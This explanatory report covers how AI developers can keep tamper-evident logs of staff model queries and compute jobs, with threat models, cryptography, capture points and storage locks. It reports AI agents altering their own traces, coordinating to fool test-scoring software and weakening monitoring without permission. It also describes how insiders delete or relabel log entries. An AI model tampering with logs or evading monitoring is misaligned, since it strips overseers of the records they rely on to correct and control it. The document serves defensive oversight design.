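# Tamper-evident audit logs of staff queries and compute use at AI developers

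## What the records are for and who might want them changed

An audit log is a record of who did what and when, which a computer system writes automatically as events happen. Banks, hospitals and software companies have kept such logs for decades, mostly to work out afterwards what went wrong. At companies that develop AI models, staff can use versions of the models that no customer sees and can run programs on thousands of specialised chips. Logs there have a further use, because they are one of the few ways for anyone else to learn what staff do with those models and chips.

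The most important entries are those for staff queries and compute jobs. A staff query is a question or instruction that an employee, or a program acting for an employee, sends to an internal model. Its entry contains both the query and the model's answer. A compute job is a program that runs on the company's chips, for example to train or alter a model. Its entry shows who started the job, what code and data it used, how many chips it ran on and how long it ran.

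A log is tamper-evident if a change or deletion leaves a mark that someone can find later. It is not designed to prevent tampering, so people with enough control over the machines can usually still alter or delete records.

Suppose that an engineer at an AI developer has access to a guardrail-free model, an internal version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers need such versions to learn how bad things could get if the guardrails failed, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies. Over three weeks the engineer sends the model forty queries about how to alter the next model's training data so that the next model will secretly favour him. He then tries the method in a small training job that uses 64 chips for nine hours. He still has administrator rights on the log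 database from an earlier post, and he uses them to delete the forty entries and relabel the job as a routine test. When the security team looks through the database four months later, it finds no gap or error message, because an ordinary database lets an administrator delete rows and then shows only the rows that remain.

### Four properties of a trustworthy log

The engineer's edits damage the log in different ways, and the remedies differ too, so it helps to keep four properties apart.

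- **Entries unaltered.** Each entry reads today as it read when the system wrote it. The relabelled training job breaks this property.
- **Order preserved.** The entries stand in the sequence in which the events happened. Had the engineer moved his queries back to a month when he had written permission for safety testing, every word of them could have stayed the same and the log would still mislead.
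- **Nothing missing.** Everything that should be in the log is there. Deletion breaks this property, and so does a query that went through a route where no software was recording. The second failure is harder to catch, since the log never held anything to delete, and it needs checks of its own against outside evidence such as chip-hours.
- **Content confidential.** Only people with a right to read an entry can read it. Staff queries contain unreleased research and sometimes private matters. The forty queries in the example also contain, with their answers, a worked method for corrupting a model, so a thief might want the log more than anything else on the server.

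A log can have any one of these properties without the others. Encryption keeps an entry confidential but does not stop an administrator from deleting it. A perfectly preserved log may cover only half of what happened. Publishing the whole log each night would make later edits easy to spot but would destroy confidentiality. Much of the engineering in this field goes into letting outsiders check a log they are not allowed to read.

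### Who might tamper

Job titles are a poor guide to who can alter a log. What counts is what each person, or program, controls.

An ordinary employee controls a login, a laptop and the choice of which tool to use, and so can usually alter records on the laptop but not the central log. Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sues former engineer over leaking Grok secrets* reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, accused a former engineer in a 2025 lawsuit of copying trade secrets from his work laptop to a personal device and then deleting browser history and system logs to hide it. These are one side's claims in a civil suit. If they are true, the engineer could delete the logs of his own actions because he controlled the laptop that stored them. A copy sent to another machine within seconds would have survived the deletion.

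A log administrator can tamper with the records without breaking in, because the job includes the power to edit the database, shorten how long it keeps entries, switch off the software that collects them, or restore last week's backup over this week's data. Administrators often hold the log's cryptographic keys as well.

Senior executives can do more damage than the administrator, even without any passwords, because they can tell the administrator what to do. They can present the order as a new retention policy, a privacy clean-up or a cost cut, and an administrator who resists may be moved to another team. Such orders can affect any safeguard that consists only of people and machines inside the company, so several of the designs in later sections place a copy, a signature or a key with an independent party.

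Outside intruders start with a stolen login and try to gain more access from there. Once they have administrator rights, they can do anything to the database that the administrator can. But they cannot give staff orders, and they may not know where copies of the log are sent. They also cannot alter entries that were sent off-site before they broke in, which is usually the case for earlier entries. Intruders commonly want to erase the signs of their own entry early on.

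The newest addition to the list is the AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own by running commands and using other software. An agent that works under an employee's credentials can open whatever that employee can open, much faster, and the log shows the employee's name. If the employee administers the log, the agent can too. It could then delete entries because someone told it to, because its own aims had gone wrong, or because it mistook old logs for junk while clearing disk space. The shared name also lets a guilty employee blame the agent.

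These parties can also act together. An executive helped by an administrator controls everything inside the company, and a design that can withstand either of them alone may fail against both together.

### Hashes, signatures and public-key encryption

Nearly every design in this field uses the same three cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as a fingerprint of the data. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change to the input gives a hash that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to recover an unknown input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash. By brute force, finding an input that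 matches a given n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts, and finding any two inputs with the same hash takes about 2ⁿᐟ². For SHA-256, the second task takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸, which is more than any foreseeable computer could make.

An auditor who noted the hash of the training job's entry on the day of the job can later hash the entry again. If the two hashes differ, the entry has changed. But if the noted hash is stored in the same database as the entry, the engineer can compute a new hash for his altered text and overwrite the old one, so the hash must be kept where a tamperer cannot reach it. Hashing is also a weak way to keep an entry secret, because an outsider who suspects that it holds one of a few dozen likely texts can hash each of them and see which one matches.

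A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a key. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature s = Sign(private key, m) from a message m, or in practice from the hash of m. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, m, s), which returns "valid" only if s came from that private key and exactly that message. The public key can't be used to forge signatures. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the text, not that the text is true, that it was signed on the date it gives, or that no other entries existed. If the log server holds the private key, an engineer who administers the server can alter an entry and sign it, and the signature will be valid.

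Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys to keep messages secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, c = Encrypt(public key, m), but only the private key can decrypt it, m = Decrypt(private key, c). This suits logs because the machine that records queries needs only the public key. If someone else holds the private key, neither the machine nor its administrator can read the entries back later. For speed, software encrypts the long entry under a fresh one-time key and uses the public key only to encrypt that short key. Encryption alone does not protect against replacement. An intruder can also use the public key, so he can delete an encrypted entry and insert one he wrote himself. The two look equally genuine until someone decrypts the replacement and compares it with other evidence.

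Hashes and signatures help detect changes to entries, and encryption helps keep the entries confidential. Protecting their order also requires each entry's hash to cover the previous entry. None of these tools can show that an unrecorded query took place.

### The case for logs that hold against the people in charge

Concern about a company's leaders comes mainly from work on concentrated power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. The paper argues that even dictators have so far depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse orders, and that replacing those people with AI systems would remove this check. In its account, the leaders of an AI company are especially well placed because they could gain sole use of the strongest models. They could also have an AI workforce make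 the next generation of models secretly loyal to them, without any other human knowing.

Their advice to developers includes information security that prevents unauthorised access to guardrail-free models and "should be robust against senior executives". They also want companies to share information on how they use their computing power. Tamper-evident logs are a small step beyond these recommendations. When people carry out an illicit project, one of them may talk, but when AI agents do the work, the log of their instructions may be the only evidence left. Reviewers also need the whole log. Most of the engineer's forty queries, such as a question about how a training filter works, look like ordinary research when read individually. Their purpose shows only in the series, and deleting the five most telling entries may be enough to hide it.

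This argument has two difficulties. *AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that it concerns AI far more capable than what existed when it was written in April 2025. And a leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to abolish the log first. The paper concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no one person can remove some of them, that others are harder to remove once they work well, and that people may never form the plan if they see no clear opportunity. This reply only partly applies to logs. An executive can order the recording to stop. If an outside party expects a signed update every hour, it can see that the recording has stopped, but it still has to act on that. This check is worth having even for readers who doubt the coup scenario, because an executive hiding a breach of the company's own safety rules would have the same motive and means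 to edit the record.

The other main argument is based on what auditors need. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far an outsider can rely on an audit of an AI company. The levels differ in many ways, including staff interviews and hardware inspection, but the table shows only the parts about records.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Records the auditor receives | What could still escape the auditor |
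|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | A limited amount of non-public information on one system | Undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records | Long-running concealment; "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
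| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure, with formally verified open-source tools | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Compute accounting here means tracking the use of chips to check that the company used them as it claims, and "cryptographic provenance" means using hashes and signatures to tie a record to its origin. At AAL-2 the auditor must assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceptive. At AAL-3 the auditor drops most of that trust but still assumes that the monitoring works as intended, which includes assuming that no engineer with administrator rights has tampered with it. Only AAL-4 aims to catch small hidden jobs and systems with their safeguards removed even when the company is trying to cheat, and it is the first level to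 list tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They accept lower levels where an audit error would do less harm. They intend the top level, AAL-4, for purposes as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and do not want it used everywhere.

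### The October 2026 charges at OpenAI

A recent criminal case is a rare example of investigators using records of what staff ask an internal AI tool. On 13 October, the Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that it had charged an employee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and everything that follows about his conduct is allegation.

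According to the L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI's security team found a thumb-size recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. Prosecutors say in their complaint that the engineer accused of planting it had earlier put questions to a "productivity tool". According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, he asked about building addresses, meeting rooms with their capacities and calendars, and where leaders and outside partners met. A later court memorandum, reported in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, says he also ran internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi government officials. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele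 companiei*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Financial Times report that the tool was OpenAI's own Codex. According to that report, he repeatedly asked Codex about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and sought internal context such as Slack messages about a ministry visit on 9 September.

Prosecutors said in a filing of 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. He was later released on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors have asked the court to revoke his release.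 KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December 2026.

The case shows what the records did and did not contain, though it involves no guardrail-free model and prosecutors do not accuse the engineer of altering a log in any of these accounts. Somebody could still read his questions to an internal tool weeks later, in enough detail to put them before a court. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the text came from the company's servers or from a device of his. The prompts about building the recorder, including how to capture audio and encrypt the memory card, went through a chatbot account associated with his wife. A log of staff queries, however well protected, would not hold prompts from a private account outside the company's systems. The complaint also mentions no footage of the installation, because the room had no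 camera in late September.

OpenAI also stated that it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. Supporting that statement requires complete and unaltered records for every system the employee could have accessed, whereas a single surviving entry can support an accusation. Outsiders currently have no way to check whether the records are complete or unaltered.

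### When an ordinary log is enough

Many security engineers would say that an ordinary log with good access control is enough to deal with ordinary insiders, and going by the allegations in the OpenAI case, they would be right. If the engineer in that case could not edit the central records, hash chains and outside signatures would have added little to the investigation. They would also add little in most cases of leaking, snooping and petty misuse. An ordinary log works when entries leave the employee's machine at once, the people who use the models do not run the log, few people hold administrator rights, a different team reviews what those administrators do, and only the company itself needs convincing. Tamper-evident designs cost more, require the company to manage keys and pay outside parties, and create more ways for staff privacy to be violated. A company that has not yet separated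 its researchers from its log administrators will gain more by doing that first.

Each of those conditions can fail. The engineer in the opening example kept an old permission, which is a common lapse. An administrator can be the culprit, an intruder can gain an administrator's powers, and an executive can order the separation of duties undone. The last condition fails whenever a regulator, an auditor, a court or the public has to rely on the record, because the company is then vouching for a record it could have edited. This is a problem even for an honest company, which cannot prove its honesty with such a log.

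### The state of adoption

Developers have published little about how they log their own staff. OpenAI said that its security team used the company's own AI product to trace the device to the employee in the October case, and that its security programme covers insiders as well as criminals and states. It did not say how it protects the underlying records from its own administrators. No public claim by any frontier developer to keep tamper-evident logs of staff queries or compute jobs had been found by early December 2026. Some may protect their records better than is publicly known, since companies seldom publish details of their internal security, but outsiders cannot rely on protections that have not been disclosed.

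In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the peak of current practice at AAL-1, where auditors take company statements largely at face value. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The closest thing to a working trial they cite is a test by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute of software from the non-profit OpenMined, which uses isolated areas of Nvidia chips to run evaluations that protect both sides' secrets. The software has so far run only on small systems outside production, and the test was meant to evaluate models, not to record what staff do with them.

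## Where model queries and compute jobs are recorded

A developer that wants a trustworthy log of staff activity first has to decide where to record that activity. A query passes through several machines on its way to a model, and a compute job passes through several more on its way to the chips. Any of these machines can be a capture point, where software turns the query or job into a log entry. Different information is available at each one, and different people control it. Layouts vary between companies, but the following is typical.

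### From login to answer

Suppose the engineer in the opening example sends one of his forty queries from a coding tool on his laptop. The laptop could record more than any other machine: what he typed, which files he had open and what he did with the answer. But because he controls the laptop, its records can only supplement those kept elsewhere.

Before an employee's tool can reach a model, the employee logs in through the company's identity service. The service checks their password, and usually a second factor, then issues a token, a short-lived pass that other machines accept as proof of identity. It can record the person, the device and the time, but it never receives the query. If the query log shows a query under the employee's name on a night when the identity service recorded no login, someone else may have used their token.

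The tool sends the query and the token to the model gateway, a service between the company's internal users and its internal models. The gateway checks whether the employee may use the requested model, adds any standing instructions, forwards the query and returns the answer. It is the best single place to record queries because it handles the employee's identity, the prompt and the answer together, whichever tool the employee uses. But the gateway requests a model by name, and an administrator of the model servers can load different weights under that name.

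The inference server holds the weights and computes the answer. It can record the exact text the model received and a hash of the weights it loaded, which identifies the model that replied. It can also record queries that bypass the gateway, but it usually can't identify who sent a query unless the gateway passes the name along.

When the model works as an agent, a tool runner carries out the commands the model requests, such as reading a file or starting a program. Without entries from the tool runner, the log might record an agent's request to delete a folder but not whether the deletion happened.

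Software on the company network could also copy the traffic between these machines, but it would have to decrypt the traffic, which is normally encrypted. Origin, a security firm, lists several practical obstacles, including programs that accept only one specific certificate and products that change their protocols often. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have built a substitute into their coding agents, which now send out records of their own activity in a common format, OpenTelemetry. Those records contain much of what network capture would show, often in more detail, but they come from the program under observation. *A²E* (2026), an auditing engine for agents, instead collects data at the points where the underlying framework executes each step, and sends it to a central server.

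A company may already collect such data to find slow or faulty software, but this data is a poor basis for an audit log because it often covers only a sample of events. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) traces sampling to Dapper, a Google system described in 2010 that kept one trace in 1,024. If traces were sampled randomly at that rate, there would be a 96% chance that none of the engineer's forty queries were kept.

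### From the scheduler to the chips

The engineer submitted his training job to the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. The job used 64 chips for nine hours, or 576 chip-hours. The scheduler can record who submitted the job, how many chips it received, and when it started and ended. It also stores the engineer's label for the job, which is only his own description.

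A launcher then starts the code on each machine and can record the hash of the code, the settings, the dataset versions and the weights from which training began. These records can expose a false label, since a job labeled "routine test" would rarely need to load the next model's training data. The storage system can also record which account read those files and whether the job saved new weights at the end.

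Monitoring software on the machines can record which process occupied each chip, for how long and at what load. It cannot show what the job was for, but its figures do not depend on what the engineer declared. Reviewers can also use these figures to look for jobs that bypassed every other capture point.

A job can load a model onto its own chips and send it thousands of queries that never reach the gateway. The scheduler then shows one job and none of the queries. To close this gap, a developer can put recording software inside such jobs, or set the storage system to release guardrail-free weights only to inference servers that record queries.

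### What an entry has to contain

No single capture point has all the facts that a reviewer needs, so an entry combines data from several.

| Field | What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Account name from the identity service, and role at the time | Ties the action to someone who can answer for it |
| Agent | The agent's own identifier, and the session in which the person started it | Separates what the person did from what the agent did under the person's name |
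| Model | Version name, hash of the weights, and which filters were on | One name can refer to different weights, and the same weights can run with or without filters |
| Prompt | What the person wrote, and the full text the model received | Software adds instructions and documents on the way |
| Answer | The full output, with any reasoning text that the system makes available | Shows whether the model refused or helped |
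| Tool calls | The tool, the arguments and the result | Shows effects outside the conversation |
| Chip-hours | Number of chips, hours and machine identifiers | Allows comparison with the chips the company owns |
| Approval | Who gave permission, for what and until when | Exposes permission that has expired or never existed |
| Time | Start and end, plus a running number | Someone can set a clock back, and the running number still shows the order |

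*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft standard proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, covers much of this list. Its format has separate entry types for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and identifiers that link each result to its call. It also identifies the recording tool separately from the agent. A developer would have to add some fields, because the draft identifies a model by name and provider, without a weight hash, and can mark work as human or AI without naming the human. A companion IETF draft places the same records in a wider format that has its own way of identifying the parties.

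Research tools for studying agents already record two of the less obvious fields. The tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, because a name may not always refer to the same model. *AgentAudit* (2026) stores the user's original request separately from the prompt the model received. The difference would matter if an engineer typed an innocent question and a file of standing instructions changed its meaning.

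### Approvals and the rest of a model's life

Even a complete record of queries and jobs leaves out the decisions that made them possible. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a single log for a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents after release. Their example is a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved it. The information is spread across emails, configuration files and several software tools.

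In one design, small pieces of software called emitters sit inside existing tools and send an event to the log whenever something relevant happens. Training software reports the start of a run, each evaluation and each saved copy of the weights, along with the versions of the code and data. Deployment software reports when a model goes live and when anyone changes its settings. Serving software reports requests, answers and when a guardrail intervenes.

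People also add events to the log. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control, limited in time or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that testing is complete. Each record includes who made the decision, the reasons for it, the models or data it covers and the supporting documents.

Events of this kind would have made the engineer's position much weaker. If the log had recorded the approval for his administrator rights, with an end date, a reviewer could have seen that he kept the rights after the job they were for had ended. The design also allows stricter rules for risky settings, such as requiring approval before any deployment. A developer could similarly require approval for queries to guardrail-free models and investigate every query without one.

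Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python, with a hook for training scripts, a component for model servers and a command-line form for human decisions. For each request, the server component records hashes of the request and the answer, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. The researchers prefer such metadata to raw text and warn that logging should not be used to justify surveillance of workers. Metadata is a reasonable default for a bank's chatbot, but it would not be enough for the forty queries, because nobody can read a person's intentions from a hash. In their design, a log entry can also link to fuller records under stricter access. Developers could keep the encrypted text there and use the hash to confirm that it had not changed.

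### An assumed size for the log

The cost of most protections depends on how much there is to protect. The calculations from here on assume a developer that records 200 million entries a day with an average size of 10 KB. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. They give

200,000,000 × 10 KB = 2 TB a day, or about 730 TB a year.

On average, 2,315 entries arrive every second, and peaks are higher.

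Agents would produce most of the assumed 200 million daily entries. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at once on its most-used internal platform. If 30,000 agents ran all day and wrote every entry, each would write about 6,700 a day, or one every 13 seconds. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a record of about 4,300 coding-agent sessions from their own daily work, with some 350,000 model steps and 430,000 tool calls, or about 81 steps per session. If each entry covered one step and its tool calls, an average session at the assumed pace would last around 18 minutes. The assumed volume is therefore plausible for one busy platform, though a large developer with several could exceed it.

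The 10 KB assumption is less reliable. It allows for roughly 1,700 words, but Zhu and colleagues found that coding agents typically work with long inputs and short outputs. An agent sends much of the earlier conversation back to the model at every step. If each entry repeated an input of 400 KB, the log would grow by 80 TB a day. The developer can avoid this by storing each new piece of text once and listing the hashes of earlier pieces in later entries, but losing one piece then damages every entry that refers to it. Compute jobs hardly affect the total, since even 100,000 job entries of 10 KB would add only 1 GB a day.

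### A recorder that the recorded person cannot write to

Many agent logs are stored where the people or programs they describe can alter them. The software in *memorywire* (2026), which manages the memories of AI agents, keeps its audit log in an ordinary database file. Its code only adds rows, but the paper acknowledges that anyone with write access to the file can change or delete them. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), whoever operates an agent could edit, cut short or reorder the logs that current systems write. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed gave records any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

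In a 2026 preprint, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues report on AI agents altering their own traces. Related behaviour has appeared in real use. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. The agents used it partly to coordinate attempts to fool or tamper with the software that scored their test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of real coding sessions, found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset.

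*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. A current model given the opportunity to edit its own transcript did not tamper with it in any of 40 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. The assumed volume implies about 2.5 million agent sessions a day, so even a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 2,500 altered records daily.

The remedy is to make the recorder a separate service with its own machines, administrators and keys. The gateway, inference servers and scheduler can submit new entries but have no command for changing or deleting old ones. Employees and their agents cannot write to it. Ghosh used this arrangement on a small scale, with software outside the agent's closed-off workspace signing a record of every tool call. In a few runs, this record showed edits that the agent had undone before it finished, which left no trace in the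 final files. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, keeps the signing key in a protected component that the agent's application cannot read, so someone who takes over the agent cannot forge its earlier entries.

Keeping the recorder separate does not fully protect the log, because a gateway administrator could still drop or alter an entry before sending it. If the inference server independently reports the same query, the administrator would have to corrupt both reports. The recorder's own administrators remain a threat, and Ghosh points out that outsiders have only his word that the signing keys were kept where they should be.

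### Whether the answer waits for the entry

Even an honest recorder can lose entries if its machine crashes. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory briefly before moving it to disk. A power failure before the move erases the data. An entry is durable once it is on disk, where it would survive a crash. To ensure this, the program has the operating system synchronise, or sync, the file and waits for confirmation.

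The gateway can release the answer before or after that confirmation. If it releases the answer first, the user never waits for the log, but a crash can leave someone with an answer and no record of it. At the assumed volume, a crash that wipes five seconds of entries from memory would lose about 11,600 of them. An engineer who can restart the recorder could also do this deliberately, by sending a query, reading the answer and crashing the recorder before the entry reaches the disk.

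The safer order has more steps:

1. The gateway gives the query a number and sends it to the recorder.
2. The recorder stores the query durably and confirms.
3. The gateway passes the query to the model.
4. The recorder stores the answer durably and confirms.
5. The gateway releases the answer.

A crash after step 2 leaves a query in the log with no answer, which a reviewer can see. A crash after step 4 leaves an answer in the log that the user may never have received. Both can confuse a reviewer, but neither hides anything that the user saw. An agent's tool calls have effects before any final answer exists, so the recorder should store each call before the tool runner executes it. If a chat tool shows answers word by word, the gateway must change step 5 by either holding back the answer until all of it is stored or storing each portion before showing it. For a compute job, the recorder stores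 the start before the scheduler hands over any chips, and a crash leaves a recorded start without an end.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how this wait affects performance. Beshane argues that a system cannot guarantee that evidence will survive a crash if it replies before writing anything durably. His prototype checks AI requests against a simple policy, records each decision, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt gives the record's position in the log and shows whether the record was durable when the prototype issued the receipt. A gateway could withhold any answer that lacks a receipt confirming a durable record. The prototype replaces an earlier system, and Beshane himself reports that the earlier system's released code did not reproduce its published performance claims.

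He ran the tests on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. The figures below are for four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

| Mode | When the caller gets a reply | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | After the check, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | After the record is in the operating system's memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | After the record's data is on disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
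| Full sync | After the data and the file's details are on disk | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than a hundred times slower. Most of the 16-millisecond wait is queueing, because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order. The wait was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests a second.

A person who waits several seconds for a model's answer would not notice an extra 16 milliseconds. An agent session of 81 steps, with two waits per step, would take less than three seconds longer. Volume is the harder problem, since 2,315 entries a second is almost ten times what the prototype could store durably. Several recorders could share the work, but the entries would no longer have a single clear order. Or one recorder could gather the entries that arrive within a few milliseconds and sync them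 together, as databases have long done. With a sync every 4 milliseconds, the average batch would contain about ten entries. Neither estimate allows for the larger size of staff-query entries, since Beshane stored fingerprints and selected details but not prompts.

After a crash, the prototype discards an unfinished last record, but it will not open a log that has a damaged complete record or a gap in the numbering. Recovering 100,000 records at restart took about one second, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. At that pace, a full day of the assumed log would take about half an hour, so an operator would want to close log files regularly and recheck only the latest one.

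A receipt does not show that an entry is true. The prototype does not verify the user, model or time that the calling program reports, so it can durably store a false entry. It also offers no defence against someone who controls the whole machine and replaces the software, keys and records together.

### Whether the model stops when the log is down

If a write to the log fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap that someone would later have to explain or hide. If a whole company applied this rule, no model would answer queries while the log was down. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to use a model unrecorded could do so by breaking the log first.

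However, under this rule a full disk could halt research across the company, and a disgruntled employee or a malfunctioning agent could cause the same halt on purpose. The halt might also block queries from security staff trying to fix the problem. After a few stoppages, managers would be under pressure to switch the rule off, perhaps permanently.

A developer can soften the rule for short outages by letting the gateway store entries on its own disk and forward them afterwards. Ten minutes of entries at the assumed volume take up about 14 GB, which fits easily on one drive. The gateway's administrators control that drive, so the entries are less trustworthy until they reach the recorder, and a time limit keeps this exposure small. Guardrail-free models should stop at once, since few people need them urgently and their misuse could do the most harm. Training jobs that are already running can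 continue, because the log already records their start and the chip monitors can keep their readings for later, but the scheduler should not start new ones. An emergency override of the stop should produce a record outside the failed system that names the person who ordered it.

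## Storage that refuses edits and deletions

Once the recorder has confirmed an entry, the developer has to keep anyone from changing it. The most direct way is append-only storage, which accepts new entries and rejects edits and deletions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from hidden modification, lists "tamper-proof logging" among the defences that AI infrastructure needs, alongside access controls and insider-threat programmes. But no storage is tamper-proof against everyone, because whoever controls the software or hardware that enforces the rule can lift the rule. If they restore it after changing the log, the log may look normal.

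### File permissions and insert-only tables

Operating systems usually use a single permission for both adding to a file and overwriting it. Linux also lets an administrator mark a file as append-only, so programs can add to the end but cannot change or delete what is already there. But root, the account with full control of a machine, can remove the mark with one command, edit the file and restore the mark.

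A database can apply the same rule to a table if its administrator lets the recorder's account insert rows but not update or delete them. A hijacked program or careless agent that has only the recorder's password then cannot change or delete existing rows. This would not have stopped the engineer in the opening example, because his leftover administrator rights would have let him grant himself the missing permission. Someone with root access to the machine can also alter the database's files directly.

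These settings cost almost nothing and prevent many accidents, but people who want to destroy logs often have the access rights to bypass them. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that investigators saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they examined. Dismissed staff are a recurring problem. Prosecutors said that a cloud engineer fired by a bank used a laptop he had not returned to run a script that deleted logs (U.S. Secret Service, 2023). In a more recent indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that two dismissed contractors deleted databases and event logs, and asked an AI tool for database commands they did not know.

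### Cloud locks and who can lift them

A developer can prevent its own administrators from overriding the rule by having another company's machines enforce it. Cloud storage services keep files as objects in containers called buckets, and many offer WORM storage, which blocks changes for a set period. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes its version in *Locking objects with Object Lock*.

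Suppose the recorder bundles each second of entries into one object of about 23 MB. When the object arrives, AWS attaches a date until which the object must be kept. The recorder can set that date itself, or AWS can calculate it from the bucket's default retention period. If someone tries to permanently delete that version before the date, AWS returns an error. If someone uploads a new object under the same name, AWS stores it as a new version and keeps the old one.

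An administrator can still hide a locked object. A delete request that doesn't specify a version succeeds and adds a "delete marker" as the current version. The locked version and its log entries are still there, but reviewers will miss them unless they list every version.

How firm the lock is depends on the setting.

| Setting | How long it lasts | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Until the set date | Any user with a special bypass permission |
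| Compliance mode | Until the set date, which users can extend but not shorten | Nobody in the account, including its root user |
| Legal hold | Until someone removes it | Any user with permission to manage holds |

Governance mode guards mainly against mistakes and ordinary users. AWS's web console sends the bypass instruction by default, so a user with the bypass permission can delete a locked object there without asking for an override. Against an administrator, governance mode is little better than an insert-only table. Compliance mode is the right choice for a log that has to withstand administrators. Adding a legal hold during an investigation keeps the evidence locked if the original retention period runs out.

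Companies can also buy locked storage to run in their own data centres. HPE's *Object Lock* describes the same two modes, and VAST Data's *S3 Object Locking Overview* states that nobody can switch locking off once it is on. But the developer owns these machines, so an employee who cannot shorten a lock through the software may still be able to wipe the disks.

### How an Ubiquiti administrator shortened the logs

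A theft in December 2020 shows how much damage one retention setting can do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer and AWS cloud administrator at a maker of wireless equipment. Prosecutors called the company "Company-1", but Slashdot identified it as Ubiquiti. Sharp used his administrator access to download gigabytes of confidential data and routed most of the traffic through a commercial service that masked his IP address.

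The indictment, as quoted on Slashdot, says Sharp also "applied one-day lifecycle retention policies to certain logs on AWS". A lifecycle policy tells the storage service to delete objects when they reach a certain age, so the service would delete the evidence automatically the next day. Many log services let customers shorten retention in this way. AWS's *Managing log retention* says customers of its ordinary log service can choose any period from one day to ten years and change it at any time.

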